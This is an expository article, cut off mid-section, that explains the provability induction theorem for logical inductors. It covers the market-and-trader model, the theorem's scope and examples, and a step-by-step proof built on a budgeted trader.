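# Provability Induction: How Logical Inductors Come to Believe Provable Sentences Before the Proofs Are Found

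## What problem does the theorem address, and what is a logical inductor?

Provability induction is a theorem about assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. It concerns logical inductors, which are computable procedures that assign a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revise those probabilities day by day. Roughly, if a fast program lists sentences that all have proofs, the probability that a logical inductor gives the nth sentence on day n tends to 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defined logical inductors and proved the theorem in *Logical Induction* (2016).

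The theorem concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with a computer that runs a known program. Someone may be unable to tell what the computer will output because the input came from a coin toss she did not see, and then only looking at the coin will help. Her uncertainty is logical if the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, because she then needs no new observation, only more time to think.

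A laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit of π in a moment. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks instead about the $10^{100}$th digit, which nobody has the computing power to find. Most people would give each possible value a probability of about one in ten, which seems sensible even though the digit is not random. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives an example from game theory in which one program reads another's source code and may have to act before it can prove what the other will do.

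### Why ordinary probability has no room for it

The one-in-ten answer violates probability theory. If A implies B, then B is true whenever A is, so $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it can be proved from the axioms of arithmetic by calculation, and so one can also prove that 1+1=2 implies φ, because anything implies a theorem. A reasoner who obeys the inequality must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2, and so must give φ probability 1. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and φ gets probability 0. The only permitted values are therefore 0 and 1, and choosing correctly between them amounts to knowing whether the digit is 7.

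Logicians call probabilities coherent when they respect logical relations in this way. As Yuan explains, a coherent assignment that gives the axioms probability 1 is equivalent to a probability distribution over the models of the axioms, the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. A theorem holds in all of these structures, so it gets probability 1. This leaves room for uncertainty only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, which excludes claims about particular digits of π.

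I. J. Good had recognised the conflict by 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited powers. Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, gave the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she must compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize.

Much of the theory's support came from arguments about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had argued that anyone whose probabilities break the axioms will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. This test is too strict for a reasoner with limited time because, as Eells noted in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Hacking and Eells both called for weaker betting conditions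 that a reasoner might satisfy without knowing every theorem. One such condition requires $\Pr(A) \le \Pr(B)$ only once somebody has proved that A implies B. This removes the conflict but leaves open what probability φ should have in the meantime.

### Why it is not enough to be right in the end

It is easy for a reasoner to assign the right probabilities eventually. It can start by giving every sentence probability 0, work through all possible proofs one after another, and change a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. Every theorem eventually gets probability 1, but only after its proof has been found.

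Full coherence in the limit is a stronger demand, since it also covers sentences that the axioms leave undecided. But *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) had already given a computable procedure that achieves it. Demski builds theories by drawing random sentences one at a time and discarding any that contradicts those already drawn. The probability of a sentence A is the chance that such a theory contains A, which is 1 if A is provable and 0 if A is refutable. No program can check in general whether a set of sentences is consistent, so the procedure searches each sample for contradictions for a limited time, backs up when it finds one, and searches longer on each new sample. The fraction of samples that contain A then approaches A's probability. If the shortest proof of A is enormous, however, samples that contain the negation of A can survive until the searches are long enough to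 find the contradiction, and Demski's convergence result doesn't bound how long that takes.

A program also cannot be coherent from the first day. It would have to give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. Checking whether a sentence's probability is nearer to 1 or to 0 would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that under a natural version of coherence requiring probability 1 for every truth of arithmetic, not just every theorem, no formula in the language of arithmetic can even define the probabilities. Tying the probabilities to provability instead makes them definable, but still not computable.

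So a computable reasoner has to be incoherent for a while, and the interesting differences between reasoners are in what they do during that time. Suppose a slow program takes the number 7 as input. We can tell without running it that "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" can't both be true. A reasoner could still put 100% on both until the run finishes, and be coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a condition that also rules out this behavior, and they found one by returning to the betting argument and limiting the bookmaker.

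### The market model

The model starts from a theory Γ, a set of axioms for proving sentences. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Γ must be consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it.

A deductive process is a computable procedure that outputs theorems as they are proved. By day n it has output a finite set $D_n$, which contains the previous day's set, and in the long run it settles everything Γ settles. A "day" is a step in the sequence. In the paper's main example, $D_n$ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic provable in at most n characters, so a theorem whose shortest proof is a million characters long enters on day 1,000,000. One can also picture the process as mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a shared database.

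The reasoner is a market, a computable sequence of price lists $\mathbb{P}_1, \mathbb{P}_2, \ldots$, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 that represents a probability, so $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi) = 0.75$ means that on day n the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75%. Writing the beliefs down separates what a reasoner already believes from what she could work out. Most people know immediately that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but with fourteen ones they have to count, and until they do, their list may give the sentence the wrong probability.

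Each price is for a share in a sentence φ. The share is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. When the price is 75 cents, anyone may buy a share from the market or sell one to it for 75 cents.

A trader is a strategy that chooses each day's buy and sell orders based on the prices so far. In one of the paper's examples, a trader compares the price of φ on day 5 with the price of "not not φ", which is true exactly when φ is. If the prices differ by δ, the trader buys δ shares of the cheaper sentence and sells δ shares of the more expensive one. With prices of 40 and 60 cents, δ is 0.2, so the trader pays 8 cents and receives 12. It keeps the 4-cent difference whether or not φ is true, because the payouts on the two holdings cancel.

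The amounts traded must vary continuously with the prices, as they do here. This is required because of sentences that refer to the market itself, such as one that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader who bought a share of that sentence whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold one otherwise would leave the market with no price at which trading stops. A continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others makes no trade at some price in between.

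A trader's success disqualifies a market only if the trader is also efficient, meaning that a program can write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This limit is partly a matter of convenience. Stricter limits would give cruder inductors that run faster. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes the choice of polynomial time as not crucial to the definition.

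To judge whether a trader is winning, the model uses plausible worlds to value shares in unsettled sentences. A world plausible on day n is an assignment of true or false to all sentences that obeys the logical connectives ("A and B" is true just when A and B both are) and makes everything in $D_n$ true. Such a world may well be impossible. For example, it can make the 87,653rd digit of π a 7 when the digit is really something else, if nothing in $D_n$ rules this out yet. As the deductive process outputs more theorems, fewer worlds stay plausible.

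Each plausible world puts a value on a trader's position, namely the cash so far, positive or negative, plus a dollar for every share held in a sentence true in that world, minus a dollar for every such share sold. If $T_i$ is the trade on day i, the possible valuations over all time form the set

$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\mathbb{P})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \,\right\}.$$

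The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above, meaning that the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever and a trader who buys one share every day. Suppose the sentence first appears in the deductive process on day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50 on 99 shares, and the most it can lose is that $49.50, in a plausible world where 1+1=2 is false. From day 100 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader's net gain is $50 on day 100 and $500 on day 1,000, and it keeps growing by 50 cents a day. The trader exploits the market because its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses are bounded. If Γ could neither prove nor refute the sentence, the same purchases would have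 no bound on their possible losses, because in some plausible worlds the trader would always be down 50 cents for every day of trading.

A trader can also exploit a market by buying only sentences that are never proved. Suppose Γ proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each cost 5 dollars. Once "φ or ψ" is in $D_n$, at least one of φ and ψ is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

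A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. Like the Dutch book argument, this requires that the reasoner not lose money to a clever opponent, but the opponent has to find its bets in limited time, and it exploits the market only if it makes unlimited winnings from a limited stake. A logical inductor can therefore misprice "1+1=2" for years and lose money on it, as long as the losses eventually stop growing. The reasoner who waits for proofs can be exploited. If Γ neither proves nor refutes a sentence, that reasoner prices both the sentence and its negation at 0 forever. A trader can then buy one share of each every day for nothing, and each pair is worth exactly one dollar in every plausible world.

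Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for every deductive process, some computable market satisfies this condition against all efficient traders at once. A logical inductor therefore exists for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. Their proof constructs an example, which they call LIA, short for "logical induction algorithm". Provability induction holds for every logical inductor, not just LIA.

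LIA sets each day's prices against a single composite trader, a weighted mixture that includes more of the efficient traders each day and holds each of them to a budget. Suitable prices can be found by considering an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the mixture would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Trades vary continuously with prices, so the adjustment is continuous, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem (any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point unmoved) it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the mixture buys only shares that cost a dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. LIA searches by brute force for rational prices close enough to these that the mixture gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day n, and less than one dollar in total. If some efficient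 trader could exploit LIA, the mixture would exploit LIA too, because it includes that trader and the budgets limit what the others can lose. Since the mixture's gains stay below a dollar, no efficient trader exploits LIA.

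## What exactly does the theorem say, and which sentences does it cover?

Garrabrant and colleagues state provability induction, their Theorem 4.2.1, in two halves. Take any logical inductor over a consistent theory Γ, with price lists $\mathbb{P}_1, \mathbb{P}_2, \ldots$. If $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ is an efficiently computable sequence of sentences and Γ proves every one of them, then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) = 1.$$

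If $\psi_1, \psi_2, \ldots$ is an efficiently computable sequence and Γ refutes every one of them, then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\psi_n) = 0.$$

The first half means that for any margin ε above zero there is a day N such that $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) > 1 - \varepsilon$ whenever n > N. For example, if ε is 0.01, then for all but finitely many n, the sentence $\varphi_n$ has a probability above 0.99 on day n. The length of the proofs does not appear in the statement.

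### What the theorem assumes

Γ must be consistent because an inconsistent theory proves and refutes every sentence. The two halves of the theorem would then require the same price to approach both 1 and 0.

The theorem requires every sentence in the sequence to be provable, but its conclusion still holds if there are finitely many exceptions, because replacing each with "1+1=2" doesn't change the limit. The theorem doesn't cover sequences with infinitely many exceptions, even if only one sentence in a million is an exception.

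The sequence is efficiently computable if some program, given n, writes out the nth sentence in a number of steps that is at most polynomial in n. If the limit is n³, the program has a billion steps on day 1,000. The limit applies only to writing the sentence, so sentences about slow computations can still be quick to write. For example, if f is a function that takes very long to compute, a program can write "f(3) > 4" by spelling out the definition of f and the number 3, without computing f(3).

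Provability induction would be false without the condition that a program can write out the sequence of theorems in polynomial time. LIA, the inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences on any given day. For each n, one can therefore compute LIA's prices for day n and search through proofs until one finds a theorem with price 0 that day. This yields a computable sequence of theorems whose nth member always has price 0 on day n. The only reason this sequence isn't a counterexample is that no program can write it out in polynomial time.

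The inductor receives only the theorems that the deductive process has output so far. It does not receive the program that generates the sequence or the information that all its members are provable. The theorem covers every efficiently computable sequence of theorems, including those for which no one will ever prove that all the members are theorems. The day N can differ between sequences and between inductors.

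### Sentences against days

One can arrange the prices in a table with a row for each sentence of the sequence and a column for each day:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varphi_1$ | **$\mathbb{P}_1(\varphi_1)$** | $\mathbb{P}_2(\varphi_1)$ | $\mathbb{P}_3(\varphi_1)$ | … |
| $\varphi_2$ | $\mathbb{P}_1(\varphi_2)$ | **$\mathbb{P}_2(\varphi_2)$** | $\mathbb{P}_3(\varphi_2)$ | … |
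| $\varphi_3$ | $\mathbb{P}_1(\varphi_3)$ | $\mathbb{P}_2(\varphi_3)$ | **$\mathbb{P}_3(\varphi_3)$** | … |

Provability induction concerns the diagonal, in bold, which contains the probability $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ that the market assigns to the nth sentence on day n. A market assigns probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ to a sequence of sentences "in a timely manner" if the gap between $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ and $p_n$ tends to 0 as n grows. For a sequence of theorems, every $p_n$ is 1. For example, let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence "1+1+…+1 is even" with 2n ones. A reasoner who has noticed the pattern and assigns the nth sentence a probability near 100% by day n is assigning the right probabilities in a timely manner.

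Following a single row to the right shows only belief in the limit, which *New paper* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of logical induction, lists as a separate property. The reasoner who waits for proofs falls short on the diagonal. If the proof of $\varphi_n$ always arrives after day n, each of her rows ends in 1s but her diagonal is all 0s.

Checking the nth sentence on day n is an arbitrary choice, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, and the theorem also covers many faster schedules. If a program can write $\varphi_n$ in polynomial time, it can also write $\varphi_{2n}$ and $\varphi_{2n+1}$ in polynomial time. The theorem applies to both new sequences, so for large n the prices of $\varphi_{2n}$ and $\varphi_{2n+1}$ are both near 1 on day n, and the reasoner comes to believe at least two sentences of the original sequence a day. The same reasoning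 works for $\varphi_{n^2}$ or $\varphi_{10n^3+3}$, because a polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial. It does not work in general for $\varphi_{2^n}$, since the program might need exponentially many steps to write it.

Each of these sequences still picks out one cell per row. A price could in principle be near 1 on day n and then fall again while the proof is still far off. A companion theorem, Persistence of Knowledge (4.2.3), rules this out for large n. It applies when the limiting prices of an efficiently computable sequence of sentences approach an efficiently computable sequence of probabilities $p_n$. The largest gap between $\mathbb{P}_m(\varphi_n)$ and $p_n$ on any day m from n onwards then tends to 0. Since every theorem has a limiting price of 1, this gives

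$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \; \inf_{m \ge n} \mathbb{P}_m(\varphi_n) = 1.$$

In the table, the prices to the right of the diagonal stay near 1 along the whole row, once one is far enough down.

### A program that is too slow to run

The main example in Garrabrant and colleagues is a program called prg, which takes a whole number as input and always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Its running time grows very fast with the input. Suppose that Γ cannot prove the general fact, so that "for every x, prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2" is not a theorem. For each particular n, however, Γ does prove

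$$\text{“prg}(n) = 0 \ \text{ or } \ \text{prg}(n) = 1 \ \text{ or } \ \text{prg}(n) = 2\text{”}.$$

The proof records every step of running prg on n until the output appears. Let f(n) be the day the deductive process finishes this proof.

Writing the nth sentence requires only the text of prg and the number n, so these sentences form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems. The price of the nth sentence on day n therefore tends to 1 as n grows. For large n, the price is near 1 by day n, which is f(n) − n days before the run finishes. If f(n) is n³, for example, and 1,000 already counts as large, the lead for the thousandth sentence is 999,999,000 days. A faster-growing f makes the lead longer. Γ doesn't prove the general sentence, so the theorem gives no reason for its price to approach 1.

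The theorem also doesn't determine which of the three outputs to expect, because the sentences "prg(1) = 0", "prg(2) = 0" and so on will usually be a mixture of true and false ones, as will those for the outputs 1 and 2. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version of provability induction for sums of prices. Exactly one of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" is true for each n, so on day n their three prices must add up to nearly 1 when n is large. The reasoner may favor the output 2 on some inputs, perhaps because a related program has given a result that often goes with it, but she cannot keep putting 100% on two different outputs while she waits for each run to finish.

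Garrabrant and colleagues compare provability induction to the work of the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced many formulas without proofs, and Hardy worked to verify them. After enough of the formulas had proved correct, Hardy could trust a new one even when he was far from being able to prove it. The comparison is loose in one respect, because Hardy knew which formulas came from Ramanujan, while the reasoner isn't told which sentences belong to the same sequence.

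### Theorems with arbitrarily long proofs

The prg example assumes that the deductive process has no shortcut to prg's output. In slides for a talk in August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence for which one can prove that no shortcut exists. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. By a standard result in logic, the diagonal lemma, there is a formula G with a blank for a number such that, for every n, Γ proves

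$$G(n) \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{“there is no proof of } G(n) \text{ in at most } f(n) \text{ characters”}.$$

Suppose G(n) had a proof from Γ of at most f(n) characters. Checking that proof is a finite computation, so Γ would prove that G(n) has a proof that short. By the equivalence, Γ would then prove the negation of G(n) as well as G(n) itself. Since Γ is consistent, there is no such proof.

G(n) is nevertheless provable. Only finitely many strings have at most f(n) characters, so one can prove in Γ, string by string, that none of them is a proof of G(n). This establishes the right-hand side of the equivalence, and G(n) follows. The resulting proof is enormous. With an alphabet of 50 characters and f(n) = 1,000, there are more than $50^{1000}$ strings to check. Γ may have a shorter proof, but by the previous argument every proof of G(n) has more than f(n) characters.

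Two paragraphs are enough to show that G(n) is true for every n, but they assume that Γ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory like Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Proofs of G(n) in Γ are so long because they cannot use that assumption.

To write G(n), one only has to put the digits of n into the blank, so the sentences are an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, and $\mathbb{P}_n(G(n))$ tends to 1. Let $D_n$ consist, as before, of the theorems provable in at most n characters, and let f(n) be $2^n$. Then G(100) cannot appear in the deductive process until after day $2^{100}$, which is more than $10^{30}$. For all sufficiently large n, the price of G(n) is still close to 1 by day n. Even $G(2^n)$ takes only about n steps to write, so its price on day n also tends to 1.

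### Consistency and halting

Garrabrant and colleagues derive six further results just by applying the theorem to particular sequences. They assume that Γ can represent computable functions, as Peano arithmetic can. Such a theory can prove the correct output of any computation that finishes, so it can prove or disprove every claim that a finite computation can check. In the table below, f is again any computable function, and each program and each theory comes from an efficiently computable list.

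| The nth sentence | Why Γ settles it | Limit of its price on day n |
|---|---|---|
| "Γ yields no contradiction within f(n) symbols" | Γ is consistent, so a check of all proofs up to that length finds no contradiction | 1 |
| "Γ′ yields no contradiction within f(n) symbols", for another consistent theory Γ′ | The same check works with the axioms of Γ′ | 1 |
| "Theory number n is inconsistent", where every theory on the list is inconsistent | A search through proofs eventually finds the contradiction | 1 |
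| "Program number n halts on its input", where every program on the list halts | One can run the program until it halts | 1 |
| "Program number n halts on its input", where Γ proves of each program that it never halts | Γ refutes the sentence by assumption | 0 |
| "Program number n halts on its input within f(n) steps", where no program on the list ever halts | One can run the program for f(n) steps and see that it has not halted | 0 |

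The theory Γ′ may be stronger than Γ. For example, let Γ be Peano arithmetic and let Γ′ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, but if ZFC is consistent, then for any particular n Peano arithmetic can prove that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. The probability that the logical inductor assigns to that claim on day n tends to 1 as n grows.

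Garrabrant and colleagues call the two results about bounded consistency unimpressive on their own, because a naive procedure that treats every theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction satisfies both. But that procedure treats an inconsistent theory as consistent until the contradiction is found, which may be long after day n. If the theories are inconsistent, a logical inductor's price for "theory number n is inconsistent" has to be near 1 by day n for large n, however long the contradictions take to find.

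The halting results have a similar structure. A procedure that gives probability 1 to every sentence satisfies the result about programs that halt, so that result is interesting only together with the two about programs that run forever. The results don't conflict with Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Each of the three concerns a list of programs that all behave alike, whereas a list of all possible programs includes some that halt and some that don't. The theorem also gives no date after which the probabilities can safely be used to tell whether a program halts.

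In their shorter account of 2017, Garrabrant and colleagues derive the result on bounded consistency from the result on halting. They let every program on the list be the same one, which searches through the proofs from Γ and halts if it finds a contradiction. Since Γ is consistent, the program runs forever, and the price of "it halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0. The bound f(n) is essential because without it the sentence would mean that Γ is inconsistent, which Γ does not refute.

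### Sequences on which the theorem gives little or nothing

Let Ack be the Ackermann function, a computable function that grows so fast that Ack(4,4) is too large to write out in decimal. The nth sentence of the next sequence is "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7". These sentences are easy to write, and Γ settles every one of them, but presumably only about a tenth are true. Because the sequence mixes theorems with refutable sentences, neither half of provability induction applies. A different theorem in Garrabrant and colleagues shows that if no strategy available to the traders can distinguish the digits from random ones, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 10%. The price of each individual sentence still goes to 0 or 1 over time.

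Removing the false sentences leaves a sequence of theorems, but to list them at a steady pace, a program would have to know the digits of π, and as far as anyone knows there is no fast way to find them. A program can list the true sentences more slowly by computing digits in the background, outputting "1+1=2" on most days, and outputting a true sentence about π whenever it has finished checking one. This sequence of theorems is efficiently computable, and its prices on the diagonal tend to 1. But by the time a sentence about π appears in it, the program has already done the computation that proves the sentence.

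The same thing happens with a list of all the theorems of Γ. A program can search through possible proofs and output each theorem when it finds a proof, repeating the previous theorem while it searches. Provability induction applies to this list but gives no anticipation, since the program lists each theorem only after finding its proof. For a theory like Peano arithmetic, no program can list the theorems by length and then alphabetically, an order that doesn't depend on proofs. If one could, we could test whether any sentence is a theorem by waiting to see whether the list includes it or passes it over.

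Finally, a sequence may repeat one theorem φ forever. Such a sequence is efficiently computable and all its members are provable, so $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ tends to 1. The diagonal then contains the successive prices of a single sentence, and provability induction guarantees only that the price is right in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues use it this way when they prove that the limiting prices are coherent. Placing φ in a more varied sequence, say as the fiftieth member, does not guarantee that its price will be right any sooner, because the day N after which the sequence's prices are reliable may be later than day 50, and even later than the day on which the proof of φ arrives.

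## Why must the price rise before the proof arrives?

The proof of provability induction is by contradiction. Suppose the price of $\varphi_n$ on day n does not tend to 1. Then, for some rational ε > 0, this price is below 1 − ε for infinitely many n. Every $\varphi_n$ is a theorem, so a share that costs less than 1 − ε dollars on day n will eventually be worth a dollar in every plausible world.

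Garrabrant and colleagues sketch a trader that profits if the prices of provable sentences stay too low. It waits for a day n on which $\varphi_n$ costs less than 1 − ε, buys one share, waits until the deductive process proves $\varphi_n$, and then starts again. Each round earns more than ε, and the trader never risks more than a dollar at a time. If such days keep occurring, its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, which no efficient trader can achieve against a logical inductor.

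The trader buys on day n, so a price that rises only when the proof arrives rises too late. In the extreme case, the reasoner who waits for proofs prices $\varphi_n$ at 0 on day n, so the trader gets each share for free and gains a dollar per round. A reasoner can avoid such losses only by pricing $\varphi_n$ near 1 by day n, for all but finitely many n.

The length of the proofs doesn't matter because exploitation has no deadline. Suppose the proof of $\varphi_n$ arrives on day $2^n$ and every price is too low. A trader that buys its first share on day 10 has to wait until day 1,024 for the proof. If it buys again that day, it has to wait until day $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits. Its profits grow very slowly, but they eventually pass every bound. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this trader to keep the proof simple, and they note that a cleverer one could exploit the market faster.

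The trader's program has to include both the program that writes the sequence and the value of ε. The inductor is given neither, but it has to avoid being exploited by any efficient trader. For any efficiently computable sequence of theorems and any ε, one of those traders has the right program and margin built in, and nobody needs to know which one.

### Turning the sketch into a permitted trader

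The sketched trader breaks two rules of the market model. Its orders jump as the price crosses 1 − ε, but trades must vary continuously with prices. It may also need more than the allowed polynomial time to find out whether a sentence has been settled. Both problems can be fixed, but the fixed trader deals in fractions of shares, so it must budget more carefully.

The trader needs a budget to limit its possible losses. Suppose it has no budget and buys every cheap share, where each $\varphi_n$ costs 85 cents on day n and its proof arrives on day 10n. By day 1,000 the trader has spent $850 on 1,000 shares, and only 100 of the sentences have been proved. In a plausible world where the other 900 are false, the trader is down $750. By day 10,000 it could be down $7,500. Every purchase eventually makes 15 cents, but the trader doesn't exploit the market because its possible losses have no bound.

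The repaired trader therefore never holds more than one unsettled share in total. If it already holds 0.4 of a share in unsettled sentences, it can buy at most 0.6 more.

To make the orders continuous, the trader replaces the sudden threshold with a ramp. At a price q, it wants to buy r(q) shares, where

$$r(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q \le 1-\varepsilon,\\[2pt] \dfrac{(1-\varepsilon/2) - q}{\varepsilon/2} & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon < q < 1-\varepsilon/2,\\[6pt] 0 & \text{if } q \ge 1-\varepsilon/2. \end{cases}$$

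It places a full order at prices up to 1 − ε, and the order shrinks steadily to nothing at 1 − ε/2. The trader now sometimes pays more than 1 − ε, but it still makes at least ε/2 on every share. The number of shares it buys on day n is the room left in its budget times the ramp:

$$b_n = \Big(1 - \sum_{i<n} u_{i,n}\, b_i\Big) \cdot r\big(\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)\big).$$

Here $u_{i,n}$ is 1 if the trader counts $\varphi_i$ as unsettled on day n, and 0 if it counts $\varphi_i$ as settled.

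The remaining difficulty is computing $u_{i,n}$ quickly. A sentence is settled on day m if all the worlds plausible on that day agree about it. To check this, a program has to compute $D_m$ and then try every assignment of true or false to its basic sentences (those not built from others with "and", "or" and "not"). With 100 basic sentences there are $2^{100}$ assignments, more than $10^{30}$. Computing $D_m$ may also be slow, since a deductive process only has to be computable.

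The trader gets around this by limiting how long each check runs. On day n, it runs the check for up to n steps on each earlier sentence $\varphi_i$ and each day m up to n. It counts $\varphi_i$ as settled if one of these checks finishes and shows that it is, and as unsettled otherwise. This takes on the order of n³ steps, which is polynomial. The trader may count a sentence as unsettled long after its proof has arrived, and so miss some bargains, but it never counts an unsettled sentence as settled. It recognises every theorem in the end, because the check that would succeed takes a fixed number of steps, which n eventually exceeds.

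The trader's program doesn't have to compute the market's prices, which an efficient program may not have time to do. It only writes a formula for each day's order, with symbols where the prices go. The values of $u_{i,n}$ don't depend on the prices, so the program can compute them and write them in as constants. It defines each day's purchase once and refers to it by name afterwards. Without names, the formula for $b_n$ would contain a copy of every earlier formula, and its length would roughly double each day.

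### A worked ledger

With ε = 0.1, the trader places a full order at 90 cents or less and no order at 95 cents or more. The table's worst case is a plausible world in which every unsettled sentence the trader has bought is false. On the days the table omits, the price of $\varphi_n$ is at least 95 cents.

| Day | Event | Shares bought | Cash so far | Worst-case worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $\varphi_3$ costs $0.85 | 1 | −$0.850 | −$0.850 |
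| 20 | $\varphi_{20}$ costs $0.70 | 0 | −$0.850 | −$0.850 |
| 30 | The proof of $\varphi_3$ arrives | – | −$0.850 | +$0.150 |
| 50 | The trader's check confirms that $\varphi_3$ is settled | – | −$0.850 | +$0.150 |
| 51 | $\varphi_{51}$ costs $0.93 | 0.4 | −$1.222 | −$0.222 |
| 5,000 | The proof of $\varphi_{51}$ arrives | – | −$1.222 | +$0.178 |

On day 20 the trader cannot buy an underpriced share because it already holds a whole unsettled share. The proof of $\varphi_3$ makes the share it holds worth a dollar in every plausible world from day 30, but the trader cannot buy again until its check succeeds on day 50.

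On day 51 the price is 0.93, which is on the ramp, so the trader orders (0.95 − 0.93)/0.05 = 0.4 of a share for 37.2 cents. If $\varphi_{51}$ were false, the trader would be down 22.2 cents overall. When the proof arrives, the 0.4 of a share is worth 40 cents, a profit of 2.8 cents.

If $\varphi_{60}$ had cost 80 cents on day 60, the trader would have tried to buy a full share, but its limit would have allowed only 0.6 of a share, for 48 cents. The trader's worst-case worth would then have been −$0.702, still a loss of less than a dollar.

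### Why the profits have no limit

Let $q_i$ be the price of $\varphi_i$ on day i, and let $B_n = b_1 + \dots + b_n$ be the number of shares bought by day n. In a world $\mathbb{W}$ that is plausible on day n, the trader's net worth is

$$\sum_{i \le n} b_i\, \mathbb{W}(\varphi_i) \;-\; \sum_{i \le n} b_i\, q_i .$$

The first sum is what the shares are worth. Every settled theorem is true in $\mathbb{W}$, and the trader holds at most one share in unsettled sentences, so this sum is at least $B_n - 1$. The second sum is what the shares cost. The trader never pays more than 1 − ε/2 per share, so this sum is at most $(1-\varepsilon/2)B_n$. Subtracting gives

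$$\text{net worth} \;\ge\; (B_n - 1) - (1 - \varepsilon/2)\,B_n \;=\; -1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\, B_n .$$

This bound holds on every day and in every plausible world, so the trader can never be down more than a dollar. With ε = 0.1, it is guaranteed to have at least broken even after buying 20 shares and to be at least $10 ahead after 220. The bound is conservative because it assumes that a whole share is unsettled and that the trader paid the highest price for every purchase. For the 1.4 shares in the ledger, it guarantees only −$0.93.

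The proof also requires $B_n$ to grow without limit. This needs an argument, because the trader could in principle buy half a share, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, and never reach a total of one. Suppose the total stayed finite. Then after some day m, all later purchases together would come to less than half a share. The trader bought only finitely many sentences up to day m, and all of them are theorems, so by some later day its checks have confirmed every one. From then on it holds less than half a share in sentences it counts as unsettled, which leaves room to buy more than half a share. Since the price falls below 1 − ε on infinitely many days, it eventually does so again, and the trader uses all its room. That purchase is more than half a share, which contradicts the bound on purchases after day m.

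So if the price is below 1 − ε infinitely often, the trader's net worth grows without limit in every plausible world and never falls below −$1, which means the trader exploits the market. The trader cannot exploit a logical inductor, so a logical inductor's price for $\varphi_n$ on day n is below 1 − ε for only finitely many n. Since this holds for every ε, the price tends to 1.

### Theorems as a pseudorandom sequence

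Garrabrant and colleagues build this trader to prove a more general theorem, Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies (4.4.2), and then derive provability induction from it in a few lines. The same theorem gives the 10% probabilities for remote digits of π.

The general theorem is about sequences in which Γ settles every sentence but no efficient method can pick out the true ones. Let a weighting assign each sentence a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to infinity. If all the weights are 0 or 1, the weighting just selects an infinite subsequence. The weights may depend continuously on the market's prices, but an efficient program must be able to write the formulas for them. Let $\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_i)$ be 1 if Γ proves $\varphi_i$ and 0 otherwise. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if every such weighting satisfies

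$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i \,\mathrm{Thm}(\varphi_i)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i} = p .$$

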